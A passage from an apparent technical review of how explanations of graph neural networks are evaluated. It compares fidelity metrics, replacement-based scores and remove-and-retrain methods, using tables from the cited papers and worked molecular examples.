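They then compared each metric with the edit distance using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They did this separately for each value of β₂ and averaged the six correlations. As the damage increases, Fidelity+ should fall and Fidelity− should rise, so their ideal correlations are −1 and 1 respectively.

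| Network and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
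| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

Robust fidelity ordered the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. Each correlation covers only six levels of damage, so a value of −0.990 means robust fidelity swapped two neighbouring levels in one of six orderings. The original metrics did badly on Tree-Cycles with both networks and on MUTAG with the GCN, but the original Fidelity+ was perfect on MUTAG with the GIN. How badly the original metric fails therefore depends on the network as well as the data.

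The test has a flaw that favours robust fidelity. Within each comparison, β₂ is fixed and β₁ varies, so the more damaged explanations are also smaller. Robust Fidelity+ therefore deletes fewer edges from them, and robust Fidelity− deletes more edges from their larger complements. If a network lost the same small amount of confidence for any missing edge, its robust Fidelity+ would fall steadily with damage and its robust Fidelity− would rise. The correlations would be a perfect −1 and 1, even though motif edges mattered no more to the prediction than other edges. Swapping motif edges for an equal number of other edges would have avoided this.

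A single graph from BA-2Motifs gives a more vivid picture. The researchers compared its true motif with a misleading explanation ten edits away that contains no information about the class:

| Explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True motif | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.169 | 0.002 |
| Misleading edges | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.009 | 0.103 |

The original scores barely distinguish the two and slightly favour the misleading edges, while the robust scores clearly favour the motif. Strangely, deleting the entire motif left the prediction almost unchanged, while deleting a tenth of it on average lowered the probability by 0.169. The network may assign this class by default to graphs without any motif, but give it a lower probability when a motif is incomplete.

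### Whether the network uses the motif

This experiment treats the planted motif as the correct explanation, so the test is fair only if the network relies on that motif. Zheng and colleagues say they can "safely assume" this because the networks are accurate. Test accuracy was at least 0.94 on the three artificial datasets, but on MUTAG it was only 0.81 for the GCN and 0.82 for the GIN, which is weak evidence that these two networks have learned the chemists' rule.

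High accuracy isn't enough either. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) presents a method that generates graphs to show what a network associates with each class. For some classes, the generated graphs differed from the true motif, which suggested that the network had learned only part of it. To check, the researchers built graphs with misleading patterns, and the network misclassified many of them as "House-X".

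*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports a similar finding for the house motif. The whole house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so does the square or the triangle alone. A network could detect houses by the triangle alone, and a faithful metric should then give an explanation no credit for including the square.

The corruption experiment wouldn't reveal such a shortcut, because it removes motif edges at random. An explanation missing more of the house's edges is, on average, also missing more of the roof's. The correlation could therefore be −1.00 even if the network used only three of the six edges.

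On molecular graphs, a network may depend more on atoms than on bonds. Deleting the bonds of a nitro group leaves its nitrogen and oxygens in the graph, so the prediction of a network that mainly counts those atoms would hardly change. Amara and colleagues found that on some real datasets, networks kept most of their predictive power after losing most of their edges. They suggest that node and edge features may matter more than structure in these datasets.

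The GIN on Tree-Grid is the only case where every fidelity metric, original or robust, trends in the wrong direction. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because GIN was designed to classify graphs and generalizes poorly to nodes in this dataset. But its test accuracy was 0.97, higher than the GCN's 0.94, which doesn't fit that explanation. A simpler possibility is that the GIN identifies grid nodes by something other than the complete grid. In that case, the metrics could be describing the network correctly and the gold standard would be wrong, but the paper doesn't test this.

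### Choosing the removal rates

Higher removal rates move the masked graphs further from the training distribution, and lower rates weaken the signal. Zheng and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.9 with the GCN and found the best agreement with edit distance at 0.1. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for Fidelity+ had the wrong sign once α+ exceeded 0.2, so the safe range can be narrow. They could find this range only because they knew the motifs. Someone without a known motif can't tune the rates this way, and could at most report fidelity at several rates and check whether the ranking of explainers changes.

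A low rate also changes what the metric measures. If α+ is small enough that samples rarely lose more than one edge, then for a single graph:

$$\text{RFid}^{+} \approx \alpha^{+} \sum_{e \in S} \big[p_c(G) - p_c(G \setminus e)\big]$$

This is the total effect of deleting the explanation's edges one at a time. In the two-edge example it gives 0.1 × (0.60 + 0.60) = 0.12, close to the exact 0.114. Edges that matter only in combination therefore add little to the metric.

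Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, and either is enough for the network to predict "mutagenic". An explanation with both groups has four edges, and deleting all of them lowers the predicted probability by 0.60. Random deletion has an effect only when it damages both groups in the same sample, which happens with probability 0.19 × 0.19 ≈ 0.036. Robust Fidelity+ is then about 0.022, a fifth of the score for the molecule with a single group. The original metric would give 0.60 for both molecules.

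### Networks that break after small removals

Robust fidelity depends on the network staying reliable when a few edges are missing, but some networks don't. The clearest measurements come from images. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng and colleagues blanked out random pixels in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A standard image classifier's accuracy fell from 73 percent to 57 percent when 5 percent of the pixels were missing, and to 42 percent when 10 percent were missing.

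They also added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from Grad-CAM and checked whether each metric scored the noisier explanations lower. For Fidelity+, the correct correlation between noise and score was −1. The original metric reached 0.81, nearly the reverse of the correct order, and robust fidelity reached 0.20, which is closer but still has the wrong sign. With explanations from another method for the same classifier, robust fidelity ordered them perfectly and the original metric reached −0.68. Robust fidelity can therefore work on a fragile model, but an evaluator can't rely on it to do so.

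Graph neural networks trained on molecules can also be sensitive to random edge removal. For one MUTAG molecule in the robust fidelity paper, deleting a random tenth of the edges outside the true motif lowered the class probability by 0.303 on average, while deleting a tenth of the motif's edges lowered it by only 0.092. Either the network uses many bonds outside the motif, or its predictions degrade when the graph is damaged in any way, and the score is compatible with both explanations.

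A simple check before using robust fidelity is to delete 5 or 10 percent of the edges at random and measure the model's accuracy. *F-Fidelity* recommends this kind of test for choosing between metrics. For fragile models, it proposes fine-tuning a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs.

### Dependence on explanation size

The removal rates are fractions, so the number of deleted edges depends on the size of the explanation. In a molecule of 30 bonds with a two-bond explanation, rates of 0.1 delete an average of 0.2 bonds for Fidelity+ and 2.8 for Fidelity−. The Fidelity+ test deletes no bonds in 81 percent of samples, compared with 5 percent for Fidelity−. Subtracting one score from the other therefore compares the effects of deleting very different numbers of bonds. This may be why the true motif of that MUTAG molecule had a negative robust difference, 0.092 − 0.303 = −0.211, although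 the misleading explanation scored lower, at −0.296.

When explainers are compared, the one with the larger explanation usually has the advantage. A 20-bond explanation loses two bonds per sample on average, ten times as many as the two-bond explanation, and its complement loses fewer than the two-bond explanation's complement. An explainer that returns the whole molecule still gets a perfect robust Fidelity− of 0. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove this limitation, which is why they computed the correlations separately for each β₂.

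Robust fidelity should therefore be used to compare explanations of the same size, as the original metric is in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) and other comparisons. But matching sizes doesn't keep the masked graphs close to the training data. At a removal rate of 0.1, a 300-edge explanation loses 30 edges per sample, which may be far too many for the network to predict reliably, while a two-edge explanation usually loses none.

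## Replacing the removed part with realistic content

Robust fidelity deletes fewer edges, but it still leaves gaps that no real molecule has. An evaluator can instead keep the explanation $S$ and fill in the rest of the graph with other plausible content. Let $R$ be a replacement for the complement, drawn from a distribution $q$, and let $S \cup R$ be the completed graph. For one graph, Fidelity− becomes:

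$$\text{Fidelity}^{-}_{\text{rep}} = p_c(G) - \mathbb{E}_{R \sim q(R \mid S)}\big[p_c(S \cup R)\big]$$

Keeping the complement and replacing $S$ gives a version of Fidelity+ in the same way.

Suppose a chemist attaches the invented molecule's nitro group to three scaffolds (a scaffold is the main body of a molecule). The network gives the three compounds probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20 for "mutagenic", with a mean of 0.65. Subtracting this mean from the original molecule's 0.90 gives a Fidelity− of 0.25, compared with 0.35 when the experimenter deleted everything except the nitro group. The network still predicts "mutagenic" for two of the compounds but not for the third, so the nitro group is enough for that prediction only in some surroundings. The network's output for an isolated fragment can't show this.

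Replacement also treats the rest of the molecule as unknown instead of absent. If $q$ matches the distribution of complements that occur with $S$ in real molecules, and the network is accurate on real molecules, the average estimates $r_c(S)$, the probability of class $c$ among all molecules that contain $S$. The score then measures only the lost information, without the network's error on masked graphs. But nobody knows the true $q$ for molecules, so each metric has to approximate it. Language model researchers face a similar problem when they replace an internal value with one from another input.

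### Random feature values

The simplest approximation leaves the edges alone and changes only the node features. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *ZORRO*, call their metric RDT-Fidelity, after rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a message can be compressed before the receiver's reconstruction becomes too poor. The explanation plays the part of the compressed message, and random values fill in the rest:

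$$\text{RDT-Fidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(X \odot M + Z \odot (1-M)) = \hat y(X)\big]\Big]$$

$X$ is the table of node features, $M$ has a 1 for every entry in the explanation and a 0 elsewhere, $Z$ holds the random values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The metric is the share of random fillings that leave the predicted class unchanged, so higher is better. It equals 1 minus an accuracy-form Fidelity− in which the entries outside the explanation are replaced with random values instead of deleted.

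Replacing the removed features with one fixed value can give even an empty explanation a perfect score. For example, a toy network outputs class 1 if the feature values of four nodes add up to zero or more. If the evaluator sets every value outside the explanation to zero, an empty explanation preserves class 1, because the sum is exactly zero. With random values, the sum is sometimes negative, so the empty explanation no longer gets a perfect score.

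Funke and colleagues found the same effect on Cora, a graph of scientific papers linked by citations. For a GCN, explanations from GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer both preserved 89 percent of predictions under a fixed filling, but their RDT-Fidelity was 0.71 and 0.84 respectively. A plain gradient method scored 0.15, the same as an empty explanation. Zorro, the explainer that Funke and colleagues proposed along with the metric, scored 0.97, but it builds explanations by repeatedly adding whichever node or feature raises RDT-Fidelity the most.

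In BAGEL, Rathee and colleagues applied the metric to molecules. On the MUTAG dataset of 188 compounds, the scores for a GCN ranged from 0.38 for several gradient methods to 0.73 for GNNExplainer. For another network, APPNP, all eight explainers scored between 0.96 and 1.00. APPNP may keep its prediction under almost any feature noise, in which case an empty explanation would score just as well. BAGEL includes an empty explanation as a baseline in its citation results but not in its molecular results.

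Rathee and colleagues draw the random values from the dataset, which they say keeps the altered inputs in the original distribution. The draws preserve how often each value of a feature occurs, but not which values occur together. MUTAG's seven features are a one-hot code for the element, so separate draws can produce an atom that is both carbon and nitrogen, or no element at all. On BA-2Motifs, the draws would change nothing, as with shuffled features, so every explanation would score 1.

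### Completing the graph with a generator

To vary the edges as well, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, trained a network that generates whole graphs around an explanation. Their metric, deconfounded subgraph evaluation (DSE), comes with a causal argument. They treat the distribution shift as a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the explanation and the network's output on it and so creates a misleading association between them. Front-door adjustment, a technique from causal inference, avoids a hidden confounder by going through an intermediate variable that carries the whole effect. Here that variable is a completed graph $\tilde G$, which contains $S$ and should look like a training graph:

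$$P(Y=c \mid do(S)) = \sum_{\tilde G} P(\tilde G \mid S) \sum_{S'} P(Y=c \mid \tilde G, S')\,P(S')$$

The notation $do(S)$ means the evaluator sets the explanation instead of observing it. The outer sum averages over completed graphs, and the inner sum averages over other explanations $S'$.

A trained network's output depends only on the graph it receives, so $S'$ makes no difference once $\tilde G$ is fixed. The inner sum then equals $p_c(\tilde G)$, and the formula reduces to the plain average over replacements, although Wu and colleagues argue that the inner sum removes a bias in earlier fill-in methods. A survey, *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (2023), describes the method as an unbiased evaluation, but for a single trained network, whether it is unbiased depends entirely on how good the generator is.

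The generator is a variational graph autoencoder. Its encoder turns each node into a random vector, and its decoder uses these vectors to compute the probability of an edge between every pair of nodes. A second network is trained to distinguish generated graphs from real ones, and the generator is trained to produce graphs that the second network misclassifies as real. Another training objective pulls graphs of the same class together. To score an explanation, the evaluator samples completed graphs, 50 in one example, and averages the outputs of the graph neural network being explained.

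Wu and colleagues tested the metrics on three datasets: TR3, in which each synthetic tree carries one of three motifs; graphs made from images of digits; and graphs made from movie reviews. They ranked six explainers with each metric and used Spearman's correlation to compare the rankings with a reference. The reference was the share of an explanation's edges that belong to the known motif or digit or, for the reviews, the judgment of 70 volunteers. On TR3, the network classified a wide range of isolated subgraphs as "cycle", so scores from deletion barely distinguished the explainers.

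| Dataset | Deletion | DSE |
|---|---|---|
| TR3 | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| Digits | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Movie reviews | 0.657 | 0.714 |

These are large gains for the first two datasets, but each correlation is calculated from only six averages. Agreement was much weaker for individual explanations. Among GNNExplainer's explanations of digits, the correlation between score and reference rose from −0.11 to only 0.17.

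The generator's graphs were also far from realistic. On TR3, the network's score for the correct class averaged 0.958 on full graphs and 0.438 on the true motif alone. The score rose to 0.603 after the generator completed the motif, so about two thirds of the drop remained. A generator that added edges at random reached 0.451. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their generator can place edges only among the explanation's own nodes. For a nitro group, those would be one nitrogen, two oxygens and one carbon, and no generator could rebuild a ring from those atoms alone.

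### Small changes weighted by typicality

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, avoid generating new content. Their metric is called OOD-resistant adversarial robustness, or OAR. It keeps $S$ and makes small random changes elsewhere, on the reasoning that changes to irrelevant edges shouldn't affect the prediction. An autoencoder trained on the dataset then judges how typical each altered graph is by trying to reconstruct it. If $L_i$ is the reconstruction loss for altered graph $G_i$, the score is:

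$$\text{OAR} = \sum_i w_i\,p_c(G_i) \qquad\qquad w_i = \frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j}$$

Suppose three altered graphs have losses of 1, 2 and 4, and the network outputs 0.85, 0.70 and 0.20 for them. Their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the strangest graph counts least, and the score is about 0.71 instead of the unweighted average of 0.58. But the weights always add up to 1, so if all the altered graphs are strange, the score is still based entirely on the network's outputs for strange graphs.

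OAR's definition allows adding edges, but the published algorithm only deletes them, which makes it similar to robust Fidelity−. Unlike robust Fidelity−, OAR deletes a fixed share of the whole graph's edges, so the number of deletions doesn't depend on the explanation's size. SimOAR, a faster version, drops the autoencoder and takes an unweighted average over lightly altered graphs.

Fang and colleagues tested the metrics on six explainers, using recall as the reference. Recall is the share of the known motif's edges that an explanation contains. For each metric, the table gives the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that have the same order under that metric as under recall, so guessing would give about 0.5. BA3 consists of synthetic graphs, each with one of three motifs.

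| Dataset | Deletion | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Digits | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Some of the ranks published for the digits don't match the scores printed beside them. By the scores, SimOAR orders all 15 pairs correctly and OAR orders 13 correctly, so SimOAR, the simpler metric, does better on that dataset.

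DSE ranked explainers of digit classifiers almost perfectly in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, but worse than chance here. Fang and colleagues ran DSE's public code, but with different explainers and a different reference, and they were promoting a rival metric. Even so, DSE isn't a dependable standard if its results vary this much between papers.

Fang and colleagues also scored artificial explanations, connected subgraphs of the same size that contained different shares of the motif. Keeping the size fixed avoids the flaw in the corrupted-motif test of robust fidelity, where the worse explanations were also smaller. OAR and SimOAR scores rose with the share of the motif. Deletion and DSE scores fell when that share was high, so both metrics scored the best explanations below some worse ones.

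It isn't clear how much the typicality weights contribute. Fang and colleagues introduce SimOAR by observing that graphs with equally many deleted edges usually get similar losses. OAR's algorithm also deletes a fixed number of edges, so its weights should be nearly equal and the two metrics should nearly agree. Yet on Mutagenicity a simple gradient explainer scored 52 percent with OAR and 75 percent with SimOAR. A difference in the share of deleted edges could explain this. Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR because it doesn't depend on a second opaque network. SimOAR took about 1 millisecond per molecule, compared with 1.8 for OAR, 1.9 for DSE and 0.13 for deletion.

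### Explainers that complete graphs during their search

Many explainers search for edges that preserve the prediction when the network receives only those edges. The out-of-distribution problem can therefore mislead the search as well as the evaluation. Several explainers fill in the removed part of the graph with realistic content before they run the network. These methods generate explanations rather than score them, so their output still has to be evaluated.

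Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*, combine the candidate from one graph with the non-explanatory part of another, chosen at random from the dataset. In terms of edge masks, where $A_b$ marks all the edges of the second graph and $M_a$ and $M_b$ are the two explanations, the mixed graph is:

$$M_{\text{mix}} = M_a + (A_b - M_b)$$

A few random edges join the two parts. With this change, PGExplainer's AUC for finding the motif rose from 0.679 to 0.920 on BA-2Motifs. On MUTAG it rose from 0.843 to 0.871, an increase smaller than the variation between runs.

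To check whether mixing reduces the distribution shift, Zhang, Luo and Wei compared the network's vectors for the explanation alone and for the mixed graph with its vector for the original graph. On MUTAG, the cosine similarity to the original was 0.775 for the true explanation alone and 0.852 for the mixed graph. On BA-2Motifs, it rose from 0.579 to 0.901. However, similarity to one original graph doesn't show that the mixed graph is typical of the dataset. The network's vectors also reflect the class it predicts, so a mixed graph can have a high similarity partly because it preserves the prediction.

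Their proof that mixing solves the problem assumes that explanations and complements are independent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object that this assumption often fails in real data. On the Benzene dataset, MixupExplainer's AUC was 0.611, compared with 0.793 for the unmodified PGExplainer and 0.845 for their own method, ProxyExplainer. ProxyExplainer trains one autoencoder to reconstruct the candidate explanation and another to produce variations of the complement, then adds the two outputs to form a "proxy graph".

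Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured the shift with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two collections of graphs. They computed it for node degrees, how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other, and the graph's spectrum, a numerical summary of its overall structure. The table shows the sum of the three distances, so lower values mean the graphs are closer to the originals.

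| Graphs | MUTAG | Benzene | Alkane-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| True explanations alone | 1.032 | 1.147 | 1.479 |
| PGExplainer's explanations | 0.813 | 0.558 | 1.123 |
| Proxy graphs | 0.317 | 0.341 | 0.237 |

The proxy graphs are clearly closer to the original graphs, but these statistics ignore which element each atom is. Swapping a carbon that has five bonds with an oxygen that has one leaves the degrees unchanged. Training also rewards closeness, because the second autoencoder receives the original complement and the objective favours proxy graphs that reproduce the original edges. If a poor candidate explanation lacks the nitro group, the autoencoder can copy the group from the complement into the proxy graph and preserve the prediction anyway.

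The gain in faithfulness was also small. Chen, Zhang and colleagues scored the explainers with robust fidelity. On MUTAG, ProxyExplainer had a robust Fidelity+ of 0.040, compared with 0.037 for MixupExplainer and 0.031 for GNNExplainer. Their AUCs were further apart, at 0.977, 0.863 and 0.682 respectively.

*D4Explainer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looks for a small change that alters the prediction while keeping the graph realistic. It trains a diffusion model, which learns to restore a graph after random edge changes, and adds a penalty if the restored graph keeps its original class. Unlike explainers that only delete edges, it can also add them. In a test on graphs labeled "tree" or "cycle", CF-GNNExplainer could delete edges from a tree until the network predicted "cycle", although the result contained no cycle. D4Explainer added the edges that complete one. Chen, Wu and colleagues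 report that it changed more than 80 percent of predictions by modifying 5 percent of the edges, and that its graphs had the lowest MMD of all the methods compared. But the diffusion model changes only edges, not node features, so it can't replace a nitro group with a group made of other elements.

*Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer as state-of-the-art baselines. However, *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) observes that evaluations of GNN explanations often still neglect the distribution shift caused by altering the graph.

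### When the replacement carries the label

Replacement can give an explanation credit for content that the evaluator added. Fang and colleagues point out that molecules with a chlorine atom in the Mutagenicity data also carry an amino group, NH₂, which is associated with mutagenicity. Suppose an explanation consists only of the carbon–chlorine bond, and the network ignores chlorine. A generator adds an amino group to 90 percent of the completed molecules. Those molecules score 0.90 and the rest score 0.20, so the average is 0.83. If the original molecule scored 0.90, Fidelity− is 0.07, and the irrelevant bond looks almost sufficient.

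Even a perfect generator would pick up the bias that Fang and colleagues blame on the generator, because the amino group does tend to accompany chlorine. The result follows from the conditional approach, which can assign importance to inputs that the network ignores. Drawing complements independently of $S$, as MixupExplainer does, breaks the link between chlorine and the amino group, but it also produces combinations that may never occur. Swapping complements between graphs in this way during evaluation can also change how explainers rank.

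DSE has a more direct leak because its encoder receives the full graph along with the explanation, so information from the original complement can reach the replacement. The training objective that groups graphs by class adds to the risk. When Wu and colleagues removed this objective, the generator's improvement over the isolated motif on TR3 fell from 0.165 to 0.068. They take this as evidence that the objective improves the generator, but it could equally mean that, with the objective, the generator was supplying the class.

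### Joining the parts and choosing the distribution

Replacements in molecules also have to obey bonding rules. The nitrogen in a nitro group has exactly one bond left for the rest of the molecule, and the oxygens have none. MixupExplainer adds connecting edges at random, so it can attach a carbon to an oxygen that is already fully bonded. The mixed graph also contains the atoms of both molecules, so two molecules of 30 atoms become one graph of 60.

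Janisiów and colleagues found that setting features to zero doesn't hide a fragment. They instead replace it with chemically reasonable fragments from a generator trained to complete molecules. This solves the valence problem but brings back the leak in another form. If an explanation contains five of the six bonds in a benzene ring, almost any sensible completion will restore the sixth, so the explanation gets credit for the whole ring. Explanations made up of scattered bonds may have so few valid completions that the generator mostly rebuilds the original molecule, which gives a Fidelity− close to 0.

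Even with valid replacements and no leak, the score depends on how often each replacement appears. The example with three scaffolds weighted them equally. If they instead make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of the replacements, in the same order, the average output is 0.815 and Fidelity− is 0.085. With proportions of 20, 20 and 60 percent, the average is 0.47 and Fidelity− is 0.43, even though the network, molecule and explanation are the same. Frequencies from the training data are appropriate for studying the molecules the network learned from, but a chemist designing new compounds may care more about scaffolds that are rare in that data. Reporting the output for each scaffold separately avoids choosing frequencies, but doesn't give a single number for comparing explainers.

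## Retraining or fine-tuning the network on masked graphs

Partial removal and replacement are both meant to make the altered graph look more like the training data. Another option is to leave the graph masked and train the network on graphs masked in the same way, so that such graphs are no longer out of distribution.

### ROAR: remove and retrain

This approach comes from image classification. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". To test an explainer that ranks the pixels of an image, the experimenter follows four steps:

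1. Replace the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image, for example the top 10 percent, with the average colour.
2. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
3. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with larger percentages, training five networks each time to average out chance differences.

The faster accuracy falls, the better the explainer scores. If a new network can still classify the images, the removed pixels held little information that isn't also in the remaining ones.

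Retraining recovered most of the accuracy lost to pixel replacement on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard classifier was right on 76.68 percent of intact images but on only 0.5 percent after Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels. A network trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Of the 76 points that the original network lost, at most 13 therefore came from lost information, and at least 63 came from the network's error on unfamiliar images.

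Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the class. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly, which made this order look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed flat until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

In ROAR tests on photographs, three common explainers (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, did far better than random. Later work on ROAR's biases makes it doubtful that these results reflect only the explainers.

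### The GInX-Eval algorithm

Amara and colleagues adapted ROAR to graphs. Their procedure, GInX-Eval, fine-tunes the existing network instead of training a new one. For each removal fraction $t$, from 0.1 upwards in steps of 0.1, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the explainer on every graph in the dataset and rank each graph's edges by their mask values.
2. Delete the top fraction $t$ of the edges from every training and test graph.
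3. Fine-tune the network on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.

The GInX score is the share of test graphs that the fine-tuned network gets wrong:

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_t(G_i \setminus S_i^t) = y_i\big]$$

Here $S_i^t$ is the top fraction $t$ of edges in graph $i$, $\hat y_t$ is the prediction of the network fine-tuned at that level, and $y_i$ is the true label. A higher score means the explainer found edges the network needed even after fine-tuning.

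A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big[\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big]$$

Suppose removing the top 10 percent of edges ranked by one explainer lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.60, and removing more edges doesn't change it further. The explainer's EdgeRank is 1 × 0.30 = 0.30. If the same drop occurs between 50 and 60 percent removal for another explainer, its EdgeRank is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, although both explainers have the same final GInX score.

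Amara and colleagues allow fine-tuning to run for up to 200 passes through the training data, the same limit as in the original training, although the term suggests a small adjustment. Their text describes fine-tuning the original network at every level, but their pseudocode overwrites the network each time, so each level would start from the previous level's copy. Anyone reproducing the scores has to choose between these two procedures.

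Some explainers give most edges a value of zero, so the order of those edges is arbitrary. Amara and colleagues therefore compare explainers at a fraction of edges close to the size of the known motif, such as 0.1 for MUTAG, 0.2 for Benzene and 0.3 for BA-2Motifs.

### Random removal is hard to beat

Deleting edges outside the motif, as the Inverse ranking does, reduced the original network's accuracy but not the fine-tuned network's. Deleting the motif, as the Truth ranking does, still clearly reduced accuracy after fine-tuning, so GInX-Eval distinguishes the best ranking from the worst.

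But the Random ranking caused about as much damage as Truth on every dataset except Benzene. Amara and colleagues suggest that random deletion removes a few motif edges, which is enough to cause this damage. Deleting 30 percent of the edges at random leaves a six-edge house intact with a probability of only $0.7^6 \approx 0.12$, which supports their explanation. Random damage may also be harder for the network to adapt to. If an explainer always removes the same edge of the house, the fine-tuned network can learn to recognize houses without that edge, whereas random deletion breaks each house differently.

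Removing edges at random also did more damage than removing those chosen by Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, RCExplainer, PGExplainer and Occlusion, which ranks edges by the effect of deleting them. Amara and colleagues conclude that these methods are no better than guessing. But random removal scores nearly the same as the known motif on most of the datasets, so it seems safer to conclude only that scoring lower than random removal doesn't show that an explainer chose unimportant edges.

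At the chosen fractions, gradient methods and Occlusion scored lowest on every dataset except Benzene. GNNExplainer, PGMExplainer, GSAT and D4Explainer were about level with Random and Truth. Fine-tuning therefore reversed the ranking from plain faithfulness, which had mostly favoured the gradient methods. The results for RCExplainer and PGExplainer are unclear, because Amara and colleagues first place both below Random and later describe them as doing well on the GInX score but badly on EdgeRank.

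The differences on real data are often small. Deleting a random half of the edges in MUTAG lowered a GIN's accuracy from about 91 to 85 percent. On MNISTbin, the GInX score rose by about 0.01.

### Hard and soft removal

These results come from hard removal, which deletes the edges. Amara and colleagues also tried soft removal, which keeps those edges in the graph but sets their weights to zero. Accuracy then fell about a tenth as much. They conclude that the network could still learn from the zero-weight edges.

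The reason is how their networks use edge weights. Their version of GIN adds a transformed copy of the edge weight to the neighbour's state to form the message. An edge with a weight of zero therefore still transmits the neighbour's state, so this operation differs from the message suppression that Di Mauro and colleagues studied. With fine-tuning, the zeros can help the network, because they mark the edges that the explainer ranked highest. For some poor explainers, accuracy rose after soft removal. Amara and colleagues attribute this to the network learning better without uninformative edges, but the network may have used the marks to find the motif.

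The size of the gap between hard and soft removal is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for the accuracy lost on MUTAG after hard removal of 90 percent of the edges in the Truth ranking, with fine-tuning. One passage puts the loss at 0.18 and another at 28 percent, compared with 10 percent for soft removal. The two figures don't match even as shares of the initial accuracy, 0.907, since 0.18 is 20 percent of that. The 28 percent may come from the curve without fine-tuning, where the loss was 0.25, or 28 percent of 0.907. If 0.18 is correct, hard removal reduced accuracy by about twice as much as soft removal, rather than nearly three times as much.

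### A different network

The most basic objection to retraining is that it tests a different network from the one the explainer explained. Suppose, in some dataset, molecules with an amino group nearly always contain chlorine, and the original network uses only the amino group. An explainer correctly selects the amino group's bonds. The experimenter deletes them from every molecule and retrains, and the new network learns to use chlorine instead. Accuracy hardly changes, so a faithful explanation gets a poor score.

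Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. This is reasonable for a network that uses most of the available information, but not for one that detects houses by the roof alone. Deleting the square below the roof could lower a retrained network's accuracy on damaged graphs even though the original network ignored the square.

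When accuracy doesn't fall, the removed inputs may be useless or redundant. Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring at many removal levels, because accuracy should drop suddenly once the last redundant copy is gone. A sudden drop reveals redundancy but doesn't show which copy the original network used.

Retraining therefore measures how much of the dataset's information about the class is found only in the selected edges. This may be useful to a chemist looking for the cause of mutagenicity, but it doesn't measure whether a particular network relies on the nitro group.

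### Labels that leak through the mask

Retraining can also produce misleading scores because the pattern of removed inputs may itself reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explainer selects the object, and the experimenter blanks it out. A retrained network can then classify every image by the position of the blank patch, so accuracy stays high and the good explainer gets a bad score.

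They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $X'$ the altered image, then:

$$I(X';C) = \underbrace{I(X';C \mid M)}_{\text{remaining pixels}} + \underbrace{I(M;C)}_{\text{mask}} - \underbrace{I(M;C \mid X')}_{\text{correction}}$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. A fair test would measure only the class information in the remaining pixels. The correction is the class information in the mask that the altered image doesn't provide. If all removed pixels have the same colour, a network can reconstruct the mask from the altered image, so the correction is zero and all the class information in the mask contributes to accuracy.

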